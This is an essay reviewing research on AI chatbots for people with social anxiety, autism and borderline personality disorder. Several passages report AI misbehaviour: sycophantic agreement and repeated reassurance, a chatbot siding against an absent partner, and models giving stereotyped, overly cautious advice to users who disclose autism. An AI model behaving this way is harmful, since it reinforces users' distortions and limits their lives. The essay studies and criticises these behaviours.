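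The largest recent trial used AI to comment on people's exercises. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults to a waitlist or to a nine-week online course that included exposure exercises and behavioral experiments. People on the course got weekly comments from a human, comments that an AI drafted and a psychologist checked, or no comments.

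At the end of the course, people who had taken it scored 13.6 points lower than the waitlist on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, a large difference. Those who got AI comments scored 1.15 points worse than those who got human comments. That gap could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for AI comments. People who got no comments did about as well as those who got them. Many participants dropped out before the final survey, including more than half of the group without comments, so the comparisons between versions of the course are unreliable.

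The result suggests that most of the benefit came from the course itself, regardless of who wrote the comments. If so, an AI coach may be useful mainly because it gets someone to do the exercises. But the trial didn't test the exposure exercises separately from the rest of the course, so we can't be sure that facing people was what helped.

The same research group had less success with an AI that people could talk to at any time. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of 34 adults an AI coach for four weeks, with a limit of 75 messages a day. One coach used CBT and encouraged exposure. The other used psychodynamic therapy, which explores hidden feelings and recurring patterns in relationships. A third group was on a waiting list.

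After the four weeks, neither coach had done significantly better than waiting. A month later, the psychodynamic group was significantly less anxious than the waitlist, but only 20 of its 34 members answered that survey. The CBT group was also less anxious than the waitlist, but not significantly. The two coaches did not differ significantly from each other, though we might have expected the CBT coach to do better if encouragement to face people were crucial. With groups this small, the study could have missed a real difference.

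People on the waitlist improved by about half a standard deviation in four weeks without treatment, more than three times as much as the Korean students improved with Luda. High scores often fall on their own, so a small drop in a study without a control group is weak evidence that the chatbot helped.

Neither trial varied how available the AI was, so the results don't establish that weekly comments work better than constant availability. The first trial had a much better result, but its course was also more than twice as long. Participants in the second trial valued instant access and the lack of judgment. One said it was easier to be themselves with the app than with a human, whose expectations they would try to meet. Another asked for limits on use because the app kept responding no matter what, which became overwhelming.

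### When the chatbot becomes the hiding place

Socially anxious people may be more likely to overuse chatbots. *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a survey by Bo Hu and colleagues of 516 Chinese users of conversational AI. Users with more social anxiety scored higher on problematic use, measured with questions adapted from a scale of social media addiction. In the researchers' model, social anxiety makes people lonely, loneliness leads them to dwell on their troubles, and they turn to AI for relief. The link between anxiety and problematic use was stronger among people who thought the AI had something like a human mind.

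The survey took place only once, so it can't establish this order of events. Heavy use might also make people more anxious, because they get less practice with other people. The study also dates from the early days of ChatGPT, when much of what people called conversational AI was still voice assistants such as Siri. More recently, *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) examines whether dependence on chatbots connects social anxiety with resilience, and whether support from other people changes that connection.

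Later work helps explain the attraction of chatbots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 people and interviewed 17. Those with more severe symptoms were more willing to use chatbots for their anxiety and particularly valued not being judged. People with milder symptoms cared more about the technology's accuracy and reliability. So the lack of judgment appeals most to the people who could learn the most from meeting someone who could judge them but doesn't.

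### Designing for rehearsal

The clearest sign that someone is rehearsing is that a real conversation follows, so a practice tool should include a plan to talk to real people. For example, the student and the AI could agree that she will ask a classmate a question later that week, and she could write down beforehand what she expects to happen. Afterward, the AI should ask what the classmate said and did. If it only asks how she thinks she came across, she will answer from the same anxious feelings that misled her before.

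This step has the best support of any design feature, but the support is indirect because no trial has compared the same chatbot with and without the step. The support comes from established therapy and from the large effect of the Swedish course.

The AI also has to stick to the plan. If she asks on Thursday morning to rehearse the question for the eleventh time, it should encourage her to go to class, because another rehearsal would only put off the conversation.

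Graded difficulty makes the first steps bearable and lowers the risk that an early rejection will put users off trying again, but the difficulty has to increase over time. VChatter let users edit a scene that seemed too hard. This is sensible on a bad day, but it also lets someone keep practicing an easy scene, such as ordering coffee from a friendly waiter, and never try a harder one. A developer could check whether users move on to harder scenes or keep repeating the easy ones.

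The case for a partner who can disapprove is based more on theory than on trials. Users can learn something from such a partner's approval, and they have a chance to find that a cold reply is bearable. In the dating simulator, though, a therapist was there to help the men make sense of the rejection, whereas a student alone in her room might take it as proof that her fears about people were right. It would be safer to start with mild disapproval, such as a character who seems bored or changes the subject, and to warn her beforehand. Researchers could test whether users who practiced with that character stay longer in a conversation with a real stranger than users whose character was always charmed.

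## Predictability and the transfer of skills in autism

Exposure therapy works on fears that are mostly mistaken, but an autistic woman who dreads going to a bar with her colleagues may have good reason to. The noise may well exhaust her, and someone may take her directness for rudeness. Staying home isn't necessarily a safety behavior, because what she wants to avoid is likely to happen.

A consistent AI could still help her by being easier to deal with than people are, or by teaching her something that she then uses with people. The strongest evidence concerns teaching, and it comes from a training program rather than a companion.

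### Why predictability may matter

*Robots for Autistic Children* (2021), a doctoral thesis by Bob Schadenberg, reports that autistic people often prefer predictable surroundings because they generally find change difficult. It adds that discomfort with unpredictability can keep a child from being ready to learn. Psychologists call a strong aversion to not knowing what will happen *intolerance of uncertainty*. Someone who has it might manage a dinner she has planned for a week, but not if her friends change the restaurant an hour beforehand.

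Conversation is hard to predict even when it is planned, because people express much of their meaning through faces, gestures and tone. Drexel University's *Too Much Going On* explains that these cues can overwhelm autistic adults. It advises others to ask them what works best, which may be chat or text instead of meeting face-to-face.

Typing removes these cues whether the user is writing to an AI or a person. An autistic user who finds ChatGPT easier to talk to than her colleagues may just be relieved to have no faces to read, and the AI's consistency may matter little.

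Some researchers expect predictability itself to help. The review *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot* uses empathizing–systemizing theory, which holds that autistic people are drawn to systems whose rules they can work out. Robots fit that description much better than people do. The review suggests that robots could therefore be an intermediate stage in learning to interact with others, and that their predictability may also reduce anxiety.

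These explanations all attribute the difficulty to the autistic person. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, which he called the double empathy problem.

*Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* describes a common empathy test in which someone tells a true story on video and then rates how they felt while telling it. Other people watch the video and judge what the storyteller was feeling, and they are scored on how closely they match the storyteller's ratings. Earlier studies relied mainly on storytellers who weren't neurodivergent, even when the watchers were. These studies could find that autistic people misread others without testing how well others read autistic people.

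If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, a predictable AI can give autistic people a rest from these misunderstandings and perhaps some practice at communicating. Non-autistic colleagues will still misread them unless those colleagues also learn how autistic people communicate.

### A robot with more or less varied behavior

Hardly any studies of AI and relationships vary consistency itself, but one robot study came close. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021), in *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children*, had 24 autistic children do activities with a robot designed to support social learning. The researchers made the robot's behavior more or less varied and measured how much the children took part and where they looked. At its least predictable, the robot never repeated a behavior from one session to the next.

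The children kept taking part when the robot was less predictable, but over time they seemed to look less at the parts of the scene relevant to the activity and more at other things. How much they took part also depended on how pronounced their autistic features were and how well they could express themselves in words.

Schadenberg and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that predictability helps keep children in a state where they can learn. They measured participation and attention rather than learning. A child who looks away from a picture of a sad face will probably learn less about sad faces, but may miss nothing by looking away while listening. The researchers expect the problem to be greatest in visual tasks.

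This result is almost the opposite of the one from the experiment in which adults faced electric shocks, where unreliable helpers attracted more attention than reliable ones. Those helpers sometimes failed to stop a shock, so people had good reason to watch them closely. The robot only behaved differently from before, and nothing bad happened to a child who stopped watching. So inconsistency may hold people's attention when they need something from the other party and lose it when they don't. This explanation is only a guess, because the participants also differed in age and diagnosis.

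Later robot studies have mostly tested whether adding a robot helps. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, a review, describes a trial by Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues in which 73 children received Pivotal Response Treatment, the same therapy with a robot, or standard care. Social communication improved most in the group with the robot. This is encouraging, but the robot's predictability may not explain the difference between the two therapy groups, since a robot is also novel and fun.

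It is also unclear what must stay the same for a chatbot to count as predictable. The robot repeated movements and phrases, but a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. A user might care about the wording, or only about the tone, the length of the answers, or the rules the model follows. Schadenberg's thesis describes predictability as poorly understood even for robots. A changed answer needn't feel unpredictable if the user can see why it changed, so an AI with consistent principles could help by explaining them.

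Even if predictability helps autistic children start learning, they must eventually use what they learn with people whose behavior varies. A robot could begin with a fixed routine and add variety as a child gains confidence. Schadenberg and colleagues' results give a reason to begin that way, but they don't show when to add variety or whether it would prepare a child for interacting with other children.

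### Practice that carried over to people

Lynn Koegel said in the early years of companion apps that the goal should be success in real life. She and her colleagues have since tested whether a chatbot can achieve this, evaluating a program named Noora in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder et al., 2025).

In each exercise, Noora presents a remark, such as a complaint about being too tired to focus, and the user decides whether it is positive, neutral or negative. The user then types or speaks a reply, and Noora grades how empathetic it is. Noora shows confetti on the screen if the reply is good, or an explanation and a sample answer if it is poor.

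Noora draws its opening statements from a pool of 330 that the team prepared and checked beforehand, according to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025). Only the feedback on users' replies is generated live.

The trial had 30 participants aged 11 to 35, all formally diagnosed with autism. They could hold a 20-minute conversation but gave suitable empathetic replies no more than 60% of the time. Half used Noora and half went on a waiting list. The Noora group was assigned ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

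Before and after the study period, each participant talked with a person who made some remarks that called for empathy. Independent raters scored the replies. The share of suitable replies rose from about 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waitlist group (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*).

Most chatbot studies never test this kind of transfer. The participants talked with a real person, without confetti to guide them. Koegel and colleagues note that in some earlier programs, skills did not carry over easily from a computer to conversation.

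The trial also tested the skills in a situation fairly close to the training. The partner was a specialist with long experience of autistic people, and the remarks resembled those in the exercises. An upset friend may give no clear opening for a reply, or may talk over it. The trial didn't test whether participants made friends or felt less lonely.

A technical fault also weakened the trial. Noora had shown the first ten people in its group some statements that didn't call for empathy, so the researchers excluded those people and recruited ten replacements, whom they matched with people already on the waiting list. Two-thirds of the people who used the working program were therefore apparently not assigned to it at random. The replacements may have been keener or more able to improve. The rise from 17% to 51% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the trial is weaker evidence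 than a fully randomized one.

A second study tested Noora in a workplace. Three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, used it before or after their shifts three days a week. They started at different times, so if each improved only after his own training began, an outside event such as a friendlier manager would be an unlikely cause.

Job coaches tested the interns with unannounced remarks, for example about a mistake at work or feeling overwhelmed. The first intern replied with empathy about half the time before he started Noora and 75% to 100% of the time after. The second rose from about 29% to steady, high scores. The third gave mostly brief, literal replies until he could dictate to the program instead of typing, and then scored as high as 90%. His case suggests that whether practice works can depend on a small detail of the interface.

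The coaches' remarks came during the working day, which makes this a better test of everyday transfer than a scheduled call. However, three people are too few to show how many others would benefit. The coaches presumably knew when each intern had begun training, which may have affected how they spoke to him.

Noora has some kinds of consistency but lacks others. It keeps the same format every day and holds every reply to much the same standard. It tells users when they have got something wrong, so it is not nonjudgmental in the sense of withholding criticism. Its praise can therefore teach them something, unlike praise from a chatbot that accepts everything. It also doesn't offer company or hold open-ended conversations. Dolan quotes Koegel as saying that it "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement".

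The trial compared Noora with a waiting list, so we can't tell which of these features mattered. Testing it against a version with the same exercises but no corrections would show whether the feedback mattered, and a comparison with a human trainer would also be useful. In *Does Theory of Mind Training Enhance Empathy in Autism?*, Holopainen, de Veld and colleagues (2018) found that training in understanding other people's thoughts and feelings made autistic children aged 8 to 13 respond more empathetically than children on a waiting list. That trial had 135 children, many more than Noora's. If a human can teach the same skill equally well, Noora's advantage may be its cost and availability.

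### Whose standard of empathy

Noora's results count as success only if one accepts its definition of a good reply. Autism Answers Back's *Noora*, a blog post whose author writes as an autistic person, objects that the program trains one side of the conversation to meet the other side's norms. The research team wrote or approved the model answers, whose style the blogger considers typical of mainstream American conversation. On this view, a higher score shows that autistic people can imitate that style when asked, but the two sides may not understand each other any better.

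Koegel and colleagues reply that they developed Noora for autistic people who ask for this kind of support. Twenty autistic adolescents and adults also tried the program before the trial, and the team made changes in response, including adding the confetti. Koegel told Dolan that many people, autistic or not, want to improve their social communication.

The reply is a good answer to the view that nobody should offer such training, because an intern who wants to keep his job has no time to wait for his colleagues to learn about double empathy. It is less convincing for the youngest participants. Two adolescents did not agree to take part, which suggests that the idea sometimes came from a parent, though it also shows that they were free to refuse.

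But even when people ask for training, a trial can measure its success poorly. The blogger points out that this trial didn't establish whether conversation partners understood the participants better, or whether participants felt more connected or respected. The researchers did ask how comfortable participants felt in conversation, which is relevant because using a learned phrase can be a small courtesy for one person and a tiring performance for another. Some participants reported more confidence.

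The blogger imagines a version that trains both sides, with model answers by autistic writers and a choice of styles. Researchers could test this idea in a workplace like the hospital. In one group, the interns would use Noora. In another, their colleagues would practice interpreting autistic ways of showing concern, and in a third, both would train. Everyone would then say how well they had understood the other person and how well they felt understood. If training the colleagues worked as well as training the interns, it would be hard to justify leaving all the work to the interns.

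Elías López, the data analyst, had a different purpose when he practiced with AI avatars. He was rehearsing how to tell people about his autism, so the conversations that followed also gave them a chance to understand him.

### Open-ended use

Most autistic people who use chatbots talk to an assistant or companion about whatever is on their mind, without exercises like Noora's. Research on this kind of use is mainly descriptive.

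In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2024) asked six autistic and six non-autistic adults to chat with the chatbot Kuki for one to four weeks. Kuki plays an 18-year-old woman from Leeds and follows rules its developers have written over about 20 years, so it is much more limited than ChatGPT. Participants averaged about 13 minutes a day with it, and the researchers analyzed the chats and interviewed everyone.

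The autistic participants were willing to talk to Kuki, but Xygkou and colleagues found no sign that they were forming a relationship with it. They expected empathy and deeper conversation, and they trusted it more than the non-autistic participants did, who kept testing what it could do and were content with basic chat. With six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. It is still a reason not to assume that autistic people want a simple, mechanical partner, since a predictable chatbot can disappoint someone who hopes to be understood.

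Newer chatbots can hold the deeper conversations that Kuki couldn't. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism, written on Reddit, X and Tumblr between 2023 and 2025. They kept posts by people who described themselves as autistic.

Many of these people valued ChatGPT's patience. One, overwhelmed at a public pool, pleaded with ChatGPT for help and got it. Another liked not having to "mask with an AI", that is, to suppress autistic traits to fit in, which takes constant effort. A third took difficult emotions to ChatGPT to avoid overburdening loved ones. Constant availability and nonjudgment are most useful in cases like these, though the third user's family may have lost the chance to help.

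Translation came up most often. People pasted confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant, and asked it to soften their own. One wanted to tell a colleague, "I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week", and ChatGPT turned the complaint into a polite request for him to take the lead.

Translation helps people deal with others right away, but it can also replace the skill it supports. One person came to need ChatGPT for every email and described the result as "the ultimate masking". Colleagues were responding warmly to a voice that wasn't the person's own. A socially anxious person may credit ChatGPT for the good response and stay afraid. An autistic person faces a further harm, since each success can seem to confirm that their natural way of speaking is unacceptable.

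Ma and colleagues propose that an AI could translate in both directions. It might add a note to a blunt message explaining that the writer's directness is a sign of honesty, not aggression, instead of rewriting the message. The recipient would then share the work of understanding, as the double empathy problem suggests they should. But a recipient might find such notes patronizing, and a writer may not want to disclose a difference in every email.

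Ma and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's agreeableness can reinforce false beliefs. They argue that autistic users may not be able to tell whether ChatGPT is validating a feeling or confirming a fact. The posts they quote are weak support for this, because the writers had noticed that ChatGPT tends to agree and were warning others about it.

Posts like these can't show how common any of this is. The researchers couldn't verify anyone's diagnosis or rule out posts written with AI, and people who don't speak or who need more support were probably underrepresented. The study also didn't compare people with and without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether translation made anyone better or worse at talking to people.

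### The same question with a diagnosis added

Autistic users often want advice as well as translation. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. The researchers changed only one sentence of the question, so the study directly tests consistency of principle.

The researchers began with 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. For each, they wrote 120 everyday dilemmas that ended in a choice between two actions. In one, a tired employee asks whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. To check that the dilemmas fitted the stereotypes, they first told the models that the user had the trait or its opposite, and the advice usually shifted. Then they removed the trait and compared the models' advice with and without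 a statement that the user was autistic. They collected 345,000 responses from six models.

Advice about social invitations changed the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% of the time when they did. Across the six models, mentioning autism made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and trying new things.

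Wohn and colleagues summarize each change as a gap:

gap = |*a* − *n*| / max(*a*, *n*)

Here *a* is how often a model recommends an option when the user discloses autism, and *n* is how often it does so otherwise. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and invitations, the gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. The formula measures relative change, so a rise from 5% to 10% gives a gap of 0.5 even though the advice would stay the same in most cases. The raw percentages are therefore a better guide to what users would notice, and for invitations they differ widely.

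Disclosing autism had a significant effect in only 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and very little effect on dilemmas about honesty or low intelligence. Stereotypes don't fully explain the changes in advice, since disclosure often had its largest effects on different dilemmas than the stereotyped trait did. Some of the change may come from a more general tendency to treat autism as a reason for caution.

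Whether this is bias depends partly on whether autism is a good reason for different advice. The researchers showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed with each other. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution and didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Eugenia Rho, who guided the research, said that "one user's bias could be another user's personalization" (Petrova, 2026, *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*).

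Both reactions make sense, because a noisy bar is harder for some autistic people. But the models were told only that the user was autistic, not whether this person minded noise, had been lonely for months, or had enjoyed the last evening out. Switching from usually recommending the drinks to usually recommending against them on that basis fails to treat like cases alike. It could also reduce the transfer of skills, since a user who follows the advice will have fewer people to practice with.

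A user would find this hard to detect. She sees only the answer to her own question, in the same calm and helpful tone as every other answer, so the steady tone can hide the fact that the model is applying its principles inconsistently. The models' explanations may hide it further. Several participants thought the models were being condescending when they saw the percentages, but judged them more kindly after reading the reasons the models gave. One participant suggested asking the same question with and without the diagnosis and comparing the answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it is a lot to expect of someone who is tired and wants to know whether to go out.

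The exact rates may not apply to current chatbots, since all six models are old and several were small. The researchers also made the models choose between two options, whereas a real user would probably describe the situation in more detail and could argue with the answer. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, so its effect on anyone's social life is unknown.

People who mention their diagnosis usually want it taken into account, so ignoring it would not solve the problem. An AI with consistent principles could ask what makes the evening hard. If the user says it is the noise, the AI might suggest that she go for the first half hour or propose somewhere quieter. It should give much the same advice to a colleague who isn't autistic but gets migraines.

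## Validation and reassurance in borderline personality disorder

An AI can treat similar cases consistently only if it can tell which cases are similar. This is especially hard with borderline personality disorder, because the same message from the same person can need a different reply a few months later.

### How relationships go wrong

People with the disorder often dread being abandoned. For example, a woman with the diagnosis might feel, after three weeks of seeing a man, that nobody has ever understood her so well. Then he cancels dinner one evening, and she decides that he is cruel and never cared about her. She sends him a dozen furious messages. When he doesn't answer, she panics and feels a strong urge to cut herself. By the weekend she may think he is wonderful again, or he may have left her.

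Guidance from NHS Scotland describes splitting as experiencing the world "in black and white" and warns that it affects patients' relationships with clinicians too. A patient may see one member of her care team as all good and another as all bad. The favored clinician may then become overprotective, while the other may start to think the team should discharge her.

About 1.5% of people have borderline personality disorder, but they account for between 9% and 25% of psychiatric emergency visits, according to *Protocol of an AI-based chatbot as an adjunctive tool* (2025), a plan for a trial in Girona, Spain. Around three-quarters of people with the disorder attempt suicide at least once.

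### Acceptance and pressure to change

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) for chronically suicidal people with borderline personality disorder, and randomized trials support it. *The Acceptance Paradigm* (2016) describes how Linehan began with problem-solving methods from cognitive behavioral therapy, which push patients to change. She then added ways of accepting their suffering, and "dialectical" methods for when therapist and patient get stuck in opposing positions.

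The Hospitalist's *Balanced therapy* explains why therapists need both acceptance and change. If a therapist concentrates on change, patients feel unheard and may quit or lash out. If the therapist instead suggests ways to accept an unhappy situation, patients may feel that the therapist doesn't understand how much they suffer.

DBT therapists validate patients' reactions without endorsing what harms them, but they also use much blunter methods. MDedge's list of DBT techniques includes confronting harmful behavior directly and giving unexpected or humorous replies. A good DBT therapist may therefore keep the same principles and goals while switching quickly between tenderness and bluntness.

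Patients can also phone their therapist between sessions for coaching. Liljedahl and colleagues give the example of a patient who calls with a strong urge to self-harm after a poor exam grade. The therapist first acknowledges how hard she worked and how anxious she is about failing the course. Then the therapist and patient plan the rest of her evening and, if the risk is high enough, make it harder for her to reach anything she might use to hurt herself.

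### When the same reply helps and harms

DBT therapists distinguish a behavior's form (what it looks like) from its function (its effect in a particular situation), and they judge whether the behavior is skillful by its function.

Suppose the woman whose date canceled dinner messages a chatbot one night in March, saying that she wants to cut herself and can't stand how she feels. She has just started therapy and can't yet bear the feeling alone, so asking for help is skillful. The chatbot replies that her pain makes sense and that she will get through the night. She calms down and doesn't hurt herself.

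By September she has learned several ways to ride out an urge, and they usually work. This time she hasn't tried any of them. She sends the same message, her sixth since dinner, mainly to hear again that nothing bad will happen. The chatbot gives the same reply, and she relaxes for twenty minutes before writing again. Her request has become a safety behavior, and the chatbot's reply has become accommodation, which is help that relieves distress now but keeps the underlying problem going.

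A therapist can't tell the difference from the words alone and would need to know how often she asks, what she can already manage, and what she is working toward. A chatbot with a good memory might have a more accurate record of how often she asks than her therapist does, because it could count her messages. It would have much less information about her abilities and goals unless she or her therapist supplied it.

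Caution can also push an AI toward accommodation. Suppose that failing to comfort her in a real crisis is 99 times as bad as comforting her once when she doesn't need it. An AI that judged each message separately should then comfort her whenever the chance of a crisis was above 1 in 100. That would be nearly every time, so a series of reasonable decisions could produce the repeated reassurance her therapist is trying to prevent.

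The chatbot could give a reply that suits both nights by asking whether she is safe, acknowledging her fear, and helping her try one of her skills right away. If she is in danger, it should get a person involved. But the attention itself might encourage her to write again, so a therapist would still need to check whether she was coming to rely on the chatbot.

Simply refusing to reassure a user who dreads abandonment could also do harm, since she may hear it as rejection. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes a user describing how it feels when an AI with safety restrictions turns away someone showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

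### What 17 psychologists hoped for and feared

Between January and June 2025, Liljedahl and colleagues interviewed 17 Swedish psychologists and asked them to imagine an AI in DBT. The psychologists worked in public psychiatric services and had practiced DBT for 6.4 years on average.

The psychologists hoped for an AI that is available, competent, adaptable and tireless, which the researchers call a "stoic helper". Many thought of using it for phone coaching. One pointed out that patients often need coaching at night, when therapists aren't available. Another said quite a few patients don't call because they don't want to be a burden. A third valued an AI's patience because "some patients maybe need to hear something very many times". Others thought it could explain confusing homework, or serve as a bridge to other help for patients who find relationships very difficult.

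These hopes also reflect what therapists find hard. Clinics provide phone coaching less often than most other parts of DBT, partly because it burdens staff. A chatbot could relieve staff, but it might not ease a patient's fear of being a burden, since only a person can show her that asking for help doesn't drive people away.

The psychologists mainly feared what the researchers call a "well-intended accommodator". One worried that an AI would be "too good at validating the invalid", since therapists often have to do the opposite of what a patient wants. The psychologist who hoped for coaching at night also feared that a suicidal patient might teach the AI her own ways of thinking until it encouraged her to harm herself. Another thought patients who relied on an outside helper might never make the skills their own, and asked what would happen if they lost that helper. A fourth worried about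 patients' trust in their own judgment, which many people with the disorder already lack.

Liljedahl and colleagues conclude that the same qualities could lead an AI either to help a patient or to accommodate her. An AI that never tires can coach her through every bad night, but it can also reassure her every time she asks. They call the difficulty of telling help from accommodation "AI functional ambiguity". Human therapists face this difficulty too, but they can withhold reassurance when unsure, whereas a sycophantic AI will tend to agree.

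The psychologists also worried about splitting between the therapist and the AI. One described a patient who chats with an AI for many hours a day and grows closer to it than to the therapist. A patient who tends to idealize people might not see the AI as just an addition to her therapy. For example, her therapist might go on vacation, end sessions on time and ask about self-harm she would rather not discuss, while the AI does none of these things. If the AI also agrees that her therapist doesn't understand her, she may quit the treatment most likely to help her.

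Some suggested introducing an AI only after the patient and therapist have built trust. One thought it should set limits as a therapist would, for example by telling an angry patient that she can't talk to it like that. This could give her practice in respecting other people's limits, though she may see little reason to respect limits set by a program she can't hurt.

The psychologists' predictions may partly reflect how the researchers conducted the interviews. The first author, a DBT psychologist who is developing his own chatbot, conducted 14 of them. After the third interview, the researchers began paying more attention to whether an AI could understand what reinforces a patient's behavior, so later participants may have raised the issue partly because of the questions. Some psychologists also saw the AI as a possible competitor, which gave them a professional reason to worry about patients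 trusting it more.

There is little evidence on whether constant availability leads to overuse, and the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports inconsistent findings from two studies that considered it. Problematic use was more consistently linked to how people saw the AI, for example as warm or emotionally intelligent. If perceptions matter more than availability, making a chatbot less available at night might remove its main benefit without doing much to prevent dependence.

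### Evidence that chatbots over-validate

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy provide the best evidence that too much agreement can harm relationships. The published version covers three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants rated their willingness to make amends and also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had talked to a non-sycophantic AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had taken their side.

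One reason may be that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If the woman whose date canceled dinner can see only his faults that night, an AI that also leaves out his side could take away one of the few things that might change her mind. She might not notice the omission, since participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

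People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

The paper's title says that sycophancy "promotes dependence", but its evidence is that participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Neither result shows that anyone came to need it. The researchers compared approval only with disapproval, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in willingness to apologize may therefore come from the disapproving AI increasing it.

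The researchers didn't recruit people for having borderline personality disorder. Agreement could do more harm to people whose view of a partner changes quickly. But disapproval might also work less well for them if they took it as rejection and stopped listening. The researchers also didn't test replies that validated the person's feelings while questioning what they had done, as a DBT therapist would try to do.

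In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues gave the same scripted messages to seven chatbots and a different group of 17 therapists. One set of messages described a conflict between the user's girlfriend and parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The researchers then counted how often each reply used various therapeutic techniques.

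| Average uses across both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the user to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirming something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Naming the user's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Chatbots and therapists named people's emotions equally often, but chatbots reassured people eight times as often. Therapists rarely promised that things would turn out well. The chatbots also wrote 3.6 times as many words, which could explain why they affirmed users more often but probably doesn't explain the whole difference in reassurance.

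The therapists' questions may matter most for people with borderline personality disorder, because a helper needs to know more about a request to judge its purpose. The chatbot Pi told the user that the girlfriend had "reacted with anger and threats" and that the user deserved someone respectful and supportive. A therapist thought this was unfair to the girlfriend, given how little anyone knew about her. If a patient had just turned against her partner, such a reply would confirm her sudden change of view.

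Therapists also said they become more directive in an emergency, but the chatbots gave plenty of instructions about everyday problems and only gentle suggestions when the user was suicidal. The study tested models from May 2024, and newer ones may do better. The scripted user also sent the same messages whatever the chatbots replied, so the study couldn't show whether reassurance led anyone to ask for more.

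### Whether helpers have to agree with each other

Despite concerns about splitting, DBT doesn't require all of a patient's helpers to tell her the same thing. Sayrs and Linehan (2019), in *DBT Teams*, set out a "consistency agreement" under which therapists on a team don't have to teach the same things or agree on the rules. Mix-ups are inevitable, as they are in the rest of life, and each one gives the patient a chance to practice her skills, so the team isn't responsible for giving her a "stress-free, perfect environment".

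Under a related agreement, when one therapist says something unhelpful, the others usually help the patient deal with that therapist instead of stepping in on the patient's behalf. An AI that followed this rule would respond to a patient's complaint about her therapist by helping her plan how to raise it at the next session, without needing to decide who was right.

NHS Scotland puts more weight on consistency, because many patients have had little experience of consistent relationships. It advises everyone involved to agree on a treatment frame, which is the set of ground rules on matters such as session times, roles and goals. It says the frame should be "firm but not rigid". According to the guidance, an unreliable frame often makes patients worse, and a shared one reduces the risk of splitting.

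The two approaches disagree more about how much inconsistency can help patients than about what should stay the same. DBT therapists may differ from each other only within the principles of the therapy, and NHS Scotland wants clinicians to respond sensitively to each patient. Both positions come from clinical experience and theory, not from trials that varied how consistent the helpers were. They suggest that an AI should work toward the same goals as a patient's therapist, but doesn't need to sound like the therapist or agree with every detail of the treatment.

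DBT also asks patients to learn and accept each therapist's personal limits. One therapist might take calls until nine and another until eleven. A constantly available AI can't give a patient practice in accepting such limits, and it could make a therapist's ordinary limits look like a lack of care.

Therapists find it hard to stick to DBT because patients can unintentionally reward them for abandoning it. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* gives the example of a patient who becomes very friendly when her therapist lets her avoid talking about a recent self-injury. To counter this, DBT therapists meet weekly as a team, and colleagues point out when a therapist has strayed from the treatment.

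AI models face similar pressure when developers train them on users' ratings. People tend to rate sycophantic replies more highly, so this training can reward behavior that a DBT team would try to correct. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that this creates a loop in which the model and the user strengthen each other's harmful beliefs. They base this argument on existing research and did not run a new test. If they are right, a chatbot for these patients would need some equivalent of the team, such as clinicians who regularly review its conversations and can change how it responds.

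### What researchers have tested so far

Liljedahl and colleagues found no research on therapeutic AI agents for borderline personality disorder, or on using them within DBT. Older digital programs, most based on DBT or cognitive behavioral therapy, have had mixed results. A meta-analysis that Liljedahl and colleagues cite found benefits for suicidal thoughts and paranoia but not for the overall severity of the disorder.

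A newer trial, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested DBT skills training in university students rather than these patients. It randomly assigned 45 students to learn DBT's mindfulness skills over 30 days using a website, the same material with a general chatbot, or a chatbot that created practice situations from their own lives and corrected their answers. The researchers excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts or fairly severe depression.

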